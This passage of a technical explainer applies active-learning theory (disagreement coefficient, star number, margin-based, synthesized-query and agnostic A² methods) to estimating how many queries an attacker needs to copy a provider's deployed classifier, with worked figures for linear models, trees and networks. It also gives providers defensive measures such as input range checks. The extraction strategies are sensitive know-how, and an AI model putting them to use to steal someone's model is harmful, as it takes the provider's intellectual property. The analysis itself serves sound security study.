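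Real traffic isn't uniform on a sphere, but Hanneke gives some rules for adjusting θ. If every set of inputs has a probability within a factor of 2 of its probability under the uniform distribution, θ changes by at most a factor of 4. This rule is of limited use with 64 features, because real data usually leave large parts of the space nearly empty, so no fixed factor relates the two distributions. If the traffic mixes two populations, say retail and business customers, θ is at most the sum of the coefficients for each.

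Some weaker guarantees cover more distributions. Wiener and colleagues report that for linear classifiers, with or without an offset, θ(r₀) grows more slowly than 1/r₀ as r₀ shrinks, whenever the inputs have a density. If the density and its support are also bounded, and the victim's boundary passes through a point of the support where the density is continuous, θ stays finite as r₀ shrinks. But the limit depends on the victim and can be very large. Suppose the victim is a linear classifier with an offset that flags only a small cap of the sphere, holding a share w of inputs. Another model in the class can leave that cap unflagged and flag a tiny one anywhere else, so θ is at least 1/w, just as for intervals.

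Course notes from the University of Washington describe θ as "often impossible to calculate" outside very symmetric cases. Theorists usually show instead that θ is finite, which is enough for a label complexity that grows with log(1/ε) but not for a provider who needs a number. The provider can get closer to a number by computing flipping costs on a sample of real traffic, at least for classes where finding the minimum-cost flip is tractable.

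### Decision trees

Decision trees had no explicit bound on θ until January 2026. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, prove that for trees of height at most h on a dataset of n points,

θ = O((ln n)ʰ).

The analysis assumes that the data form a regular grid of integer values and that no path from the root to a leaf of the decision tree tests the same feature twice.

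Both assumptions keep the tree from isolating small groups of inputs. A tree that may test one feature twice can test whether the amount is above 99 and then whether it is at most 100, isolating the thin slice where the amount is exactly 100. Such slices are like the tiny interval in the earlier example. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues show that, without the restriction on repeated features, θ is at least of order n^(1/k) for any dataset of n distinct points with k features and trees of height 2 or more.

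The grid assumption rules out a similar trick with correlated features. Suppose one feature is a person's height in centimetres and another is the same height in inches. A tree can then test one for the lower limit and the other for the upper limit without repeating a feature. In the extreme case, where all the points lie on a diagonal line, a tree can isolate any single point, and θ is of order n. The bound still holds if the points have different weights, as long as the weights stay within a fixed range.

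Most deployed trees fail these conditions, because standard tree-fitting software reuses features freely and real features are correlated. The bound is also weak at realistic sizes. For trees of height 3 on a grid of a million points with six features, with all constants set to 1, the bound on θ is (ln n)³, or about 2,600. The VC dimension d, which Soltani Moakhar and colleagues put at order 2ʰ(h + ln k), is about 38. At ε = 0.01%, θ·d·ln(1/ε) is about 930,000 queries, nearly the whole grid, compared with 380,000 for random querying. The result is useful for showing how the number of queries scales with very large datasets, but not for estimating how many queries a provider's particular tree would take to steal.

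### Neural networks

For neural networks, spare capacity is the main difficulty. With three extra hidden units, a network using the common ReLU activation (which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise) can add an arbitrarily thin ridge to its output through any chosen input. If the attacker's class has one hidden layer with three more units than the victim needs, and nothing limits the size of the weights, then some network in the class can change the victim's label on any given input while agreeing with the victim almost everywhere else. Under a continuous input distribution, θ(ε) is then 1/ε, and CAL has no guaranteed advantage over random queries.

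θ is smaller only under conditions that exclude such ridges. Zhu analyses a version of CAL for networks that approximate a smooth function, and its label complexity has θ as a factor. Even at the largest possible θ, this version needs no more labels than passive learning, up to logarithmic factors. Zhu finds that θ grows more slowly than its maximum if, for example, the inputs come from a countable set, and that it stays bounded under stronger structural conditions on the data. *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (2022) describes a preprocessing step that helps meet such conditions by discarding networks that are clearly not close to the function the attacker wants to approximate. Zhu leaves a comprehensive analysis of θ to future work.

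So a provider with a neural network has no general value of θ to put into the formula. If θ for a given class is 1/ε, that shows only that CAL with that class is a poor attack.

### The star number: the worst case over all traffic

If a provider doesn't know what traffic the attacker cares about, or wants an estimate that holds for any traffic, the relevant quantity is the star number s, introduced in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014). It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which F contains a central model and, for each input in the set, another model that disagrees with the central one on that input but agrees with it on the rest of the set.

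The blocklist from the previous section has s = 1,000. Its central model blocks nobody, and each of the other models flips one account. Thresholds have s = 2, because moving a threshold can flip the nearest input on either side by itself, but flipping one further away also flips those in between. Intervals have an infinite star number, because for any number of inputs, we can start from an interval that contains none of them and use a tiny interval to pick out any one. If every interval must have a width of at least 0.1 on a line of length 1, s is between 20 and 22.

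Linear classifiers with an offset also have an infinite star number in two or more dimensions, since a straight line can cut off any single point on a circle. The same is true of the class with 64 features and no offset, because if one feature always equals 1, its weight acts as an offset for the other 63.

The star number is at least as large as the VC dimension d, and it can be infinite even when d is small. Intervals, for example, have d = 2 and an infinite star number. The star number is also the largest value that the disagreement coefficient θ can take over all input distributions and victims.

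Hanneke and Yang's theorem concerns pool-based learning in the realizable case. They consider the best possible learner and ask how many labels it needs against the worst combination of victim and input distribution. Up to constants, this number is at least the largest of

min(s, 1/ε), d and log(min(1/ε, |F|)),

and at most

min(s, d/ε, s·d/log s)·log(1/ε).

If s is finite, the number of queries grows only with log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. If s is infinite, the number is at least of order 1/ε, the same dependence on ε as for random queries. The confidence level has little effect as long as δ is below 1/3.

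The lower bound uses the same argument as the blocklist. The traffic is spread evenly over a star set of about 1/ε inputs, so each input gets slightly more than a share ε of the traffic. The victim could be the central model or any model that differs from it on the label of exactly one input in the set. A copy that gets that input wrong misses the error target, and each query checks only one input, so the attacker has to query a constant fraction of the set.

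If the star number s is finite and not large, an attacker can copy the classifier to high fidelity with few queries under any traffic. An infinite star number is much less informative, because it shows only that some victim in the class takes many queries to copy under some traffic, which may be nothing like the provider's own. The linear classifier over 64 features has s = ∞, but its θ is only about 20 when inputs are uniform on the sphere. Hanneke and Yang's lower bound also assumes that the attacker can only query inputs from the pool, so it may not hold for an attacker who can write their own inputs.

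### Attacks that do better than θ suggests

CAL's dependence on θ is hard to avoid. Hanneke shows that CAL makes, in expectation, at least Pr[DIS(B(f\*, r))]/(2r) queries among its first 1/r inputs, half the ratio in the definition of θ. But an attacker can be more selective than CAL, which queries every input whose label is in doubt.

Margin-based methods do this for linear classifiers. Balcan, Broder and Zhang introduced them in *Margin Based Active Learning* (2007). The attacker keeps a copy of the classifier and queries only inputs in a narrow band around the copy's decision boundary. After each round, the attacker refits the copy to the answers and narrows the band.

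The sphere shows why this helps. Suppose the inputs have 64 dimensions and the attacker knows that the victim's boundary is within 1.8° of the copy's. About 20% of inputs are close enough to the copy's boundary for their labels to be in doubt, and CAL would query any of them. But an input near the edge of that region is in doubt only because the victim might be tilted straight towards it. For any one candidate victim, about 98% of the disagreement with the copy lies in a narrower band around the copy's boundary that contains 5% of inputs. The attacker can ignore the other 15% and accept a small error there.

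This removes the factor √d. Disagreements make up only about one part in √d of the inputs in CAL's region, so locating them takes more labels than in the narrow band, where they make up a constant fraction. Each round in the band needs a number of labels proportional to d and halves the remaining angle, so the total is of order d·log(1/ε). *Active and Passive Learning of Linear Separators under Log-Concave Distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2013) extends this to all distributions whose density has a concave logarithm, once the features have been transformed to have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation. These include the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on any convex body.

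For d = 64, d·ln(1/ε) is about 290 at 99% fidelity and 590 at 99.99%, against 7,400 and 14,800 for the simplified CAL bound. The counting argument in the previous section gave a minimum of 675 queries for 99.99%, so the true constant multiplying d·ln(1/ε) must be above 1. Even if it were 5, the attack would need 1,450 queries at 99%, less than a quarter of the 6,400 random ones. This changes the conclusion from the table, because a margin-based attack might help an attacker who wants a rough copy of a linear model, even though CAL may not.

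A provider should therefore use d·log(1/ε) for a linear victim if its traffic looks roughly log-concave. This guarantee doesn't apply to traffic with several separate clusters, because such traffic isn't log-concave.

### Reaching a target without being able to prove it

θ partly reflects the labels a learner needs to be certain that its model is good. *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, by Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, is an early version of the work by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan mentioned in the previous section. It separates two kinds of label complexity. The verifiable label complexity is the number of labels a learner needs to output a good model and a valid bound of at most ε on the model's error. The true label complexity is the number it needs to output a good model, whether or not it can tell that the model is good.

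Classifiers that answer 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it illustrate the difference. The learner collects a large pool of unlabelled inputs and queries them at random until the victim answers 1. It then runs two binary searches, one on each side of that input, to find the ends of the interval. If the victim never answers 1, the learner outputs "always 0".

Suppose the attacker wants ε = 0.1% and has a pool of 10,000 inputs. If the victim flags 5% of inputs, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding a flagged input within 59 random queries, and the two binary searches take at most 28 more. If the victim flags nothing, the default answer is right from the start, as in Hsu's example. But to be 95% sure that the victim doesn't flag some interval holding 0.1% of inputs, even one at a known location, the attacker would need about 3,000 random queries, all answered 0. Ruling out every such interval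 takes on the order of 1/ε queries under any strategy.

The general advantage over passive learning described in the previous section concerns the true label complexity. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for intervals and for linear classifiers with an offset, both under uniform inputs, this complexity grows only with a power of log(1/ε), times a constant that depends on the victim. They also construct distributions, which they call "somewhat contrived", on which even some simple classes don't allow savings that large.

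This is consistent with Hanneke and Yang's lower bound of order 1/ε for intervals. Hanneke and Yang fix ε and then pick the worst victim for it, an interval only slightly wider than ε, whereas Balcan and colleagues fix the victim and let ε shrink. Finding an interval that holds 0.2% of inputs takes about 500 queries, which is a lot for an attacker who wants 99.9% fidelity. But finding it still takes about 500 if the attacker wants 99.9999%, where random querying would take about two million. The fixed-victim analysis suits a provider, who has one particular victim and can work out its constant.

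Balcan and colleagues get some of their results by splitting a class into easier parts. The class of intervals, for instance, splits into the intervals that flag something and the single model "always 0". The learner runs a separate method on each part, with a share of the query budget, then compares the resulting models to choose one.

Hanneke gives a more general method for cases where the disagreement region does not shrink. Suppose every answer so far has been 0. CAL would query any new input x, since a tiny interval could still cover it. Hanneke's method picks another input z from the disagreement region and assumes that its label is 1. Any interval that contains z and is consistent with the answers so far must fit between the 0s on either side of z. If x lies beyond those 0s, all such intervals label it 0, so the method infers that the victim would also answer 0 and skips the query.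 For richer classes, it may have to assume labels for several inputs at once, up to a number limited by the VC dimension. The inferred labels are correct for almost all inputs in the long run, but the method never gives the attacker a certificate.

A provider running test attacks on its own model should therefore ignore the attacker's stopping rule, measure the copy's fidelity on fresh traffic after every batch of queries, and record the query count when fidelity first reaches the target.

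## Which inputs the attacker can send, and how that changes the bound

CAL and the margin-based attack query only inputs drawn from the victim's traffic, but few query interfaces enforce this. Most accept any input in the right format, including a payment that no customer would make. Upper bounds from pool-based learning still hold for such an interface, because an attacker who may send anything may also send natural inputs. The lower bounds no longer hold, because an attacker who synthesizes inputs may need only 11 queries to steal a classifier that takes a pool-based attacker up to 999.

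### How large the gap can be

These two figures come from a small version of an example by Wang and Dughmi. The traffic consists of 1,000 equally likely points, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The victim is a linear classifier that flags exactly one of these points. Its boundary is a straight line just inside the circle, perpendicular to the radius through the flagged point. The attacker knows all of this except which point the victim flags.

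An attacker who can query only the 1,000 points faces the blocklist problem again. Each answer of 0 rules out a single point, so the search may take 999 queries.

Suppose the attacker can now query points on a larger circle of radius 10. The victim's boundary is a straight line, so it extends to this circle and leaves nearly half of it on the flagged side. The first query therefore splits the 1,000 candidates into groups of about 468 and 532. The attacker can choose each later query to split the remaining candidates in half, so 11 queries always find the flagged point. In general, for linear classifiers in the plane, a pool-based attacker needs order 1/ε queries under worst-case traffic, while order log(1/ε) queries are enough for an attacker who can synthesize them.

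Intervals on a line remain hard whether the attacker queries from a pool or synthesizes inputs. Moving a tiny interval changes the labels only at its old and new positions, so a query anywhere else doesn't help distinguish the two positions. Both classes have an infinite star number, which is enough to show that both are hard with a pool, but not to show how they differ when the attacker may synthesize inputs.

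Wang and Dughmi's proof for the plane holds for any traffic inside a square. The attacker draws a sample of inputs and finds a centre point such that every line through it has at least a third of the sample on each side. The attacker then queries the corners of a suitable frame around the sample and, if necessary, the centre and two edge midpoints. The answers determine the labels of at least a twelfth of the sample, and the attacker repeats the process on the inputs still unlabelled. Each round takes at most seven queries, so labelling 10,000 inputs takes at most about 740.

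### Linear classifiers with many features

Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Point Location and Active Learning*, extend this to any number of features. Their attacker first draws about d/ε unlabelled inputs, enough that a linear classifier matching the victim on all of them is very likely to be within ε of it. Synthesized queries then determine the labels of the whole sample. The number of queries is of order

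d·log²(d)·log(d/(εδ)).

With d = 64, 95% confidence, natural logarithms and constants set to 1, this is about 13,000 queries for 99% fidelity and 18,100 for 99.99%. Random querying takes 6,400 and 640,000. By this formula, synthesizing queries doesn't reduce the number needed for a rough copy, but greatly reduces it for a close one. The formula holds for every input distribution, so having traffic in separate clusters doesn't protect a provider's linear classifier against synthesized queries. The margin-based guarantee, by contrast, required roughly log-concave traffic, which excludes such clusters.

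Classifiers that flag few inputs show a different kind of gap. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, study linear classifiers with an offset when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Let p be the share of inputs that the victim flags. With a pool of m inputs, an attacker who wants to get the error below p/2 needs about

d/(p·log m)

queries, up to further logarithmic factors. The first flagged input takes about 1/p queries to find. In many dimensions, random inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, so that first find says little about where the next flagged input is, and the search more or less starts again. Only after about d finds does their average point in the right direction.

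With synthesized inputs, one find goes a long way. In the simplest case, the attacker runs a binary search between the flagged input and an unflagged one to reach the boundary, then changes one feature at a time to work out its slope. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a more robust method that takes about

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε)

queries, where polylog means some power of the logarithm. For d = 64 and p = 1%, leaving out all logarithms, the pool costs 6,400 queries and synthesis costs 164. The logarithms matter at this size, though. For a pool of a million inputs, log m is about 14, so the lower bound for pools is much weaker than 6,400. The theorem is more telling for thousands of features, where an attacker would need an astronomically large pool to do much better than random querying.

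The 1/p term comes only from the queries needed to find flagged inputs. As Diakonikolas and colleagues point out, an attacker who already has a few flagged inputs can skip these queries. A spammer, for instance, has plenty of emails that a spam filter flags.

An attacker limited to a pool of inputs can sometimes do about as well as one who synthesizes them. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* gives two conditions under which this holds for linear classifiers without an offset. No plane through the origin may have positive probability, and every range of directions must contain some inputs or their mirror images. Order d·log³(d)·log(d/(εδ)) queries are then enough for the pool-based attacker. Real data often violate the first condition. For example, if a feature is exactly 0 for 30% of customers, then 30% of inputs lie on a plane through the origin. If either condition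 is dropped, there are distributions on which an attacker needs order 1/ε queries with a pool but only order log(1/ε) with synthesized inputs.

Even when both conditions hold, the attacker may need an enormous pool of unlabelled inputs. The general attack in the proof needs a pool that grows exponentially with the number of features. With three or more features, for any pool size fixed in advance, there is a distribution that meets both conditions but for which the attacker still needs order 1/ε queries. So if an interface really accepts only natural inputs, that restriction can make the classifier much harder to steal.

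### What input checks can do

The 11-query attack used points ten times further out than any real input. The method in *Point Location and Active Learning* can also require inputs far from the data when the victim has an offset. A provider can refuse such inputs, and the effect on the bound depends on the shape of the region it still accepts.

Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, analyze inputs spread evenly over a ball, with no queries allowed outside it. For linear classifiers with an offset, even an attacker who synthesizes inputs then needs at least order

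(1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1))

queries. In two dimensions this is the cube root of 1/ε, about 22 for ε = 0.01%, and they show that this order is enough. In 64 dimensions the exponent is 63/65, which is almost 1/ε. The victim may cut off a small cap anywhere on the ball's surface. Many such caps fit side by side without overlapping, and each query tests only one of them. A square behaves differently, because any line that crosses it separates at least one corner from another, so four queries are enough to detect it.

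*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) notes that if all N features can only be 0 or 1, learning a classifier from label queries alone may require querying all 2ᴺ inputs. Suppose a linear classifier over ten yes-or-no features flags exactly one of the 1,024 combinations. An attacker limited to valid values may need 1,023 queries to find it. If the interface also accepts 1,000 as a feature's value, ten queries are enough. Each query sets one feature to 1,000 and the rest to 0, and the classifier flags this input exactly when the secret combination has a 1 for that feature.

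Range checks take little compute, but they mostly protect victims that flag almost nothing. In the ten-feature example, a copy that never flags anything already has 99.9% fidelity if all combinations are equally likely. If a victim flags 5% of its traffic, an attacker with natural inputs finds a flagged one after about 20 random queries. The binary search from that input to the boundary only queries points between two valid inputs, so a range check on continuous features doesn't stop it.

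### Other classes of model

Nobody has found a counterpart to the star number for synthesized queries. Wang and Dughmi first try adapting the teaching dimension, which is closely tied to the star number. The teaching dimension is the number of labelled inputs that a teacher who knows the victim must show a learner to determine the labels of a whole sample. In the pool-based version, the teacher picks these inputs from the sample. Wang and Dughmi let the teacher use any inputs and call the result the synthesized teaching dimension. It correctly distinguishes the two earlier examples. For linear classifiers with d features it is at most d·2ᵈ however large the sample, while for intervals it grows with the sample.

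Their counterexample is a class that is easy to teach but hard to learn. Each model draws a curve and outputs 1 for every point on or below it. The curve is flat except for one triangular bump. One part of the class has 1,000 possible bump positions. Each position occurs in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, and the height of the flat part is slightly different in every model. A teacher needs only two points, one just above the flat part and one just below it. These determine the height, which identifies the model and therefore the bump.

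The attacker doesn't know where to put those two points. Testing the bump positions one by one takes up to 999 queries, and a binary search over the heights takes about 1,010. Wang and Dughmi prove that combining them doesn't help much. With 250 tests, each of one bump position or one height, the chance of finding the bump is at most about 25%, and each query reveals the results of at most two such tests. If the traffic is spread evenly over the tips of the 1,000 possible bumps, an attacker who wants less than 0.1% disagreement has to find the right bump, so the number of queries needed is again of order 1/ε. The existence of a few inputs that would confirm a copy is therefore no evidence that an attacker can find the copy with few queries.

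Wang and Dughmi define the synthesized halving dimension of a sample of m inputs as the number of queries, chosen as a batch, that is enough to rule out about half of the labellings still possible, at any stage and whatever the answers. If this number stays bounded as m grows, the attacker can label the whole sample with order log m queries, which is exponentially fewer than m. They conjecture that the converse holds for infinite classes, meaning that an attacker can label every sample with order log m queries only if the halving dimension stays bounded.

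The proof covers only attacks that are almost perfectly efficient, with at most log₂(m) queries plus a constant. Finite classes show how the result could fail for less efficient attacks. Suppose 20 groups contain about a million models each. The attacker can find the right group in at most 20 queries and then read off the model's number, bit by bit, in 20 more. But ruling out the first half of the models means ruling out half of the groups, which takes about 10 queries. With more and larger groups, this first halving takes more and more queries, although the total stays logarithmic in the number of models. It is not known whether the same can happen within a single infinite class.

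A provider with a decision tree or a neural network therefore has no general formula for how many queries an attacker needs when using synthesized inputs. The earlier counting bound still applies, and any known attack on the class gives an upper bound, but the gap between the two may be wide.

### Why the attacker still needs to know the traffic

Synthesized queries reduce the number of labels the attacker needs, but the attacker still needs unlabelled inputs or some other knowledge of how the traffic is distributed. Suppose an attacker has located the payment service's threshold between 0.619 and 0.621. If scores are uniform, only 0.2% of payments fall in that gap. But if a popular subscription always scores 0.6205 and makes up 30% of payments, the copy could be wrong on 30% of the traffic. An attacker with a sample of real payments would see the cluster and could learn its label with one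 more query.

Attackers often have inputs from a source similar to the one in deployment, but not the same. Suppose no set of inputs is more than C times as likely in deployment as in the attacker's pool. If the inputs on which the copy and the victim disagree have probability at most ε/C in the pool, they have probability at most C·(ε/C) = ε in deployment. So the attacker can keep disagreement in deployment to at most ε by running the same attack with the stricter target ε/C.

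How many queries this adds depends on how the label complexity grows as ε shrinks. Random querying goes from d/ε queries to C·d/ε, while a method that needed d·ln(1/ε) now needs d·ln(1/ε) + d·ln C. The table shows both for the linear classifier with d = 64 and 99% fidelity in deployment, with constants set to 1.

| Largest probability ratio C | Random queries | Queries at d·ln(C/ε) |
|---|---|---|
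| 1 | 6,400 | 290 |
| 10 | 64,000 | 440 |
| 446 | 2.9 million | 690 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because small differences in each feature multiply. If the 64 features are independent and each has values that are up to 1.1 times as likely in deployment as in the pool, C can reach 1.1⁶⁴, or about 446. A pool that differs slightly from deployment can therefore make an attack by random queries impractical while adding only a few hundred queries to an efficient active one. The active attacker still needs a number of unlabelled inputs that grows in proportion to C, and the logarithmic guarantee must hold for the pool's distribution.

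If some kind of input occurs in deployment but never in the pool, no finite C exists and the argument gives no guarantee. For example, an attacker who has only adult scans might train a copy that agrees with a medical classifier on every adult scan but disagrees with it on every child's scan.

A finite C is sufficient but not always necessary, because only the sets where two models in the class can disagree matter. A linear boundary learned in one region extends to all the others. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* uses this to draw the labelled inputs from one distribution and measure the error on another, with no limit on the ratio between them. The pool must cover every direction or its opposite, and the deployment distribution must assign probability zero to every plane through the origin. Neural networks can behave quite differently in different regions, so there's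 no reason to expect that what is learned in one region will extend to others.

### From geometric error to fidelity

Some attacks on linear classifiers guarantee a small geometric error, the distance between the two unit weight vectors, whatever the traffic.

*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) gives an attack of this kind for classifiers without an offset. The attacker sets all features except two to zero and finds the ratio of those two weights, signs included, by binary search. The attacker then treats the two features as one, repeats the search with a third, and continues until all d features are included, which takes d − 1 searches. Each search needs log₂(π/η) queries, rounded up, to be accurate to within η, and the final geometric error is then at most 5η(d − 1). For d = 64 and a geometric error of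 0.0001, the attack takes 63 searches of 24 queries each, or 1,512 queries.

To convert this into fidelity, start with the angle between the two weight vectors. A distance g corresponds to an angle θ with g = 2·sin(θ/2), so for small errors the angle in radians is practically equal to g. Now look at the plane that contains both vectors. The two boundaries cross this plane as two lines through the origin, and the classifiers disagree on inputs in the two opposite wedges between the lines. Each wedge has angle θ. If the distribution is the same in every direction, the wedges together contain a share 2θ/2π of the inputs, so

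disagreement = θ/π,

as *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) also notes for the uniform distribution on a sphere. A geometric error of 0.0001 therefore means disagreement on about 0.003% of inputs, or 3 in 100,000.

The conversion also works in reverse, from a fidelity target to a query count. When traffic is spread evenly in all directions, the attack of Chen and colleagues needs at most 945 queries for 99% fidelity and 1,386 for 99.99%. The counting argument gave minimums of about 256 and 675 for the same targets. Unlike most figures in the theory, these include all constants, so a provider knows the number of queries needed for this class and this traffic to within a factor of four.

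*Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018) shows that two classifiers with the same offset disagree on at most a fraction θ/π of inputs. An error in the offset increases this bound by the share of inputs between the two parallel boundaries.

With other distributions, the formula can overestimate or underestimate how often the copy and the victim disagree. If every real input is at least 1° away from the victim's boundary, a copy with a geometric error of 0.0001, or 0.006°, agrees with the victim on all of them. The formula can also underestimate disagreement because of a feature's units. Suppose 63 features lie between 0 and 1, the last one is the account balance in cents, and the victim ignores the balance. A copy that gives the balance a weight of 0.0001 has a geometric error of about 0.0001. For a customer with $10,000, this weight adds 100 to the score, while the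 other features together contribute at most 8 in either direction, so the copy flags the customer. If all customers have at least that much money and the victim flags 1% of them, the two disagree on 99% of the traffic.

An attacker with a sample of inputs can avoid this problem by rescaling. If the traffic is Gaussian with mean zero, a linear change of coordinates gives all features equal variance and removes their correlations. The distribution is then the same in every direction, so the disagreement is θ/π, where θ is the angle in the new coordinates. For an unknown distribution, *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) describes how to test a sample to check whether the traffic is close enough to Gaussian in the relevant respects. If the sample passes, the disagreement is at most a constant times the angle.

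## When the attacker's model class does not contain the victim: the agnostic bounds

CAL assumes that some model in the attacker's class matches the victim exactly. Attackers rarely know the victim's design that well. Suppose the payment service mostly flags payments with a score of 0.62 or more, but also uses the customer's country, which the attacker's thresholds ignore, and this reverses the answer for 3% of payments at every score. The best threshold is still 0.62, but it disagrees with the victim on 3% of payments. The error rate of the best model in the class is ν, so here ν = 3%.

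A single answer can then ruin the attack. In the earlier run of CAL, the first query was a payment with a score of 0.35, and the answer was 0. If this payment is one of the exceptions, the answer is 1, and CAL removes every threshold above 0.35, including 0.62. All the remaining thresholds flag every payment above 0.35, so CAL never queries those payments and cannot correct the mistake. The final copy disagrees with the victim on at least 28% of payments.

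The attacker gets no warning, because CAL queries an input only if each possible label fits some surviving model, so the version space never becomes empty. The disagreement region also keeps shrinking, so the certificate described earlier soon indicates that the copy's error is near zero. Such accidents are common. In a run of 16 queries, the chance of hitting at least one exception is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%.

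Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning* that binary search has the same weakness. They add that active learners tend to query noisy inputs, because the most informative inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, where labels are often least reliable.

### Dropping a model only on strong evidence

Letting a model make several mistakes before dropping it isn't enough, because the attacker's queries are not a random sample of the traffic. Suppose model A disagrees with the victim on 2% of payments, all from one country, and model B disagrees on 10%, scattered everywhere. If the attacker mostly queries payments from that country, A looks far worse than B. In the realizable case, the choice of queries couldn't mislead the attacker this way, because a single disagreement with the victim rules out a model wherever the query came from.

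Balcan and colleagues' algorithm, A² (for "agnostic active"), deals with both problems. It keeps a set of surviving models and works in rounds:

1. Draw random inputs from the traffic, keep those on which at least two surviving models differ, and query them.
2. For each surviving model, compute the share of these answers it gets wrong, with lower and upper confidence limits on its share of mistakes in the whole disagreement region.
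3. Drop every model whose lower limit is above the smallest upper limit.
4. If the disagreement region is still more than half as large as at the start of the round, add more queries and repeat. Otherwise start a new round in the smaller region.
5. Stop when the gap between the smallest upper limit and the smallest lower limit, multiplied by the probability of the region, is at most ε.

Suppose the limits on each model's error rate are 10 percentage points either side of the measured rate, and the best model so far gets 4% of the answers wrong. Its upper limit is 14%. A model that gets 30% wrong has a lower limit of 20%, which is above 14%, so A² drops it. A model that gets 20% wrong has a lower limit of 10%, so A² keeps it. CAL would have dropped all three at their first mistake.

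Sampling only from the disagreement region does not bias the comparison between the surviving models. Outside the region, they all give the same labels and so make the same mistakes. Any difference in how often they disagree with the victim comes from inside the region, which A² samples at random.

A² keeps the best model, h\*, as long as the confidence limits hold. The lower limit for h\* is then at most its true error rate, which is no higher than any other model's. That other model's true error rate is at most its upper limit, so the lower limit for h\* can't exceed it. The attacker calculates limits many times, and each calculation could fail by chance, so A² allows the k-th one a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)). These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many calculations there are.

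The savings come from the last step, which multiplies the uncertainty inside the region by the region's share of the traffic. If the region contains 10% of the traffic, an uncertainty of 10 points inside it is only one point overall. A passive attacker would have to reduce the uncertainty to one point directly, which takes about 100 times as many answers because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of answers.

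Even if the region doesn't shrink, an attacker using A² needs at most about twice as many answers as a passive learner that uses the same limits. The first round takes at most as many answers as the passive learner needs. Each time the region halves, the limits can be twice as wide, which takes at most half as many answers, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … is 2. With the limits that Balcan and colleagues use, the passive learner needs on the order of d/ε² answers, up to logarithmic factors, however small ν is.

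### Where the terms of the bound come from

For threshold classifiers, Balcan and colleagues prove two bounds that hold for any input distribution. If ν is below ε/16, A² needs on the order of log(1/ε) queries, up to smaller logarithmic factors, as in the realizable case. If ν is above ε, it needs on the order of ν²/ε² queries, again up to logarithmic factors.

In the second case, the region halves quickly until its probability is not much larger than ν. From then on, exceptions can make up a large part of the region, and the surviving thresholds may all look about equally good. To rank them to within ε overall, the attacker must measure their error rates inside the region to within about ε/ν, which takes on the order of (ν/ε)² answers.

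Similar reasoning gives a bound for any class. The disagreement coefficient θ now refers to balls around h\*, the best model in F, because the victim lies outside F. Suppose every surviving model has excess error at most γ. Then each survivor disagrees with the victim on at most a share ν + γ of inputs, while h\* disagrees with the victim on a share ν. Wherever a survivor and h\* give different labels, at least one of them differs from the victim, so they disagree with each other on at most a share 2ν + γ of inputs. All the survivors are therefore in the ball of radius 2ν + γ around h\*, and the disagreement region has probability at most θ·(2ν + γ).

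The attacker now wants to halve γ. To do this, the attacker must compare the survivors with h\* to within about γ/2. Only inputs on which two models differ affect the comparison, and these make up at most a share 2ν + γ. As with passive learning, this takes about d·(2ν + γ)/γ² random inputs. But the attacker only has to query those that fall in the disagreement region, which gives

θ·(2ν + γ) · d·(2ν + γ)/γ² = θ·d·(1 + 2ν/γ)².

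While γ is much larger than ν, the bracket is close to 1, and each halving costs about θ·d queries. There are at most log₂(1/ε) such halvings. Once γ is well below ν, the cost is about 4θ·d·ν²/γ², which quadruples with every halving. The last halving, with γ near ε, then costs more than all the earlier ones together. So the total is of order

θ·d·(ν²/ε² + log(1/ε)),

up to further logarithms.

The smallest ball in the argument has radius 2ν + ε, so θ only has to cover radii at least that large, which can make it much smaller than before. In the class of two intervals, θ was 10,000 for a victim with a single interval and ε = 0.01%. With the same ε and ν = 5%, θ can't exceed 10. But the number of queries may still be high, because the factor ν²/ε² is 250,000.

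Random querying takes order d·ν/ε² labels when ν is well above ε. Dividing the ν²/ε² term above by this number leaves θ·ν, so the attacker saves labels over random querying only if θ is below 1/ν. For the linear classifier with 64 features and uniform inputs on the sphere, θ at the new floor is about 9 when ν = 5% and ε = 1%. The ratio θ·ν is then about 0.45, and the constants left out of the formula could cancel a saving that small.

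### Versions an attacker could run

A² itself needs slightly more queries than this bound because its confidence limits are equally wide for all models, even for two that differ on only a few inputs in the region. This adds a second factor of θ. On the sphere, θ² is proportional to d, so θ²·d is proportional to d². This matches Balcan and colleagues' result for linear classifiers, where A² needs on the order of d²·log(d)·log(1/ε) queries, apart from the confidence term, if ν is below ε/(16√d).

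The algorithm of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, introduced earlier as a way to run CAL, needs only one factor of θ. For each new input x, the attacker fits one model with x labelled 0 and another with x labelled 1, each with as few mistakes as possible on the earlier data. In the realizable case, the attacker ruled out a label if no model fitted it, but here a label is ruled out only if it forces more mistakes than the other label by more than a confidence margin. If so, the attacker records the other label, which with high probability is the one h\* gives, without querying x. The victim may answer differently on x, but recording h\*'s label does no harm, since it can only improve h\*'s error count relative to other models'.

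Hanneke credits this algorithm with "a new standard for computational and aesthetic simplicity". It's still harder to run than CAL because finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is intractable in general, so an attacker would have to use an approximate fit. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) gives a later method that keeps no version space. It queries each input with a probability that depends on how evenly matched the two labels are, and corrects for the uneven sampling by giving more weight to labels it was unlikely to request.

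### Why ν²/ε² is unavoidable in general

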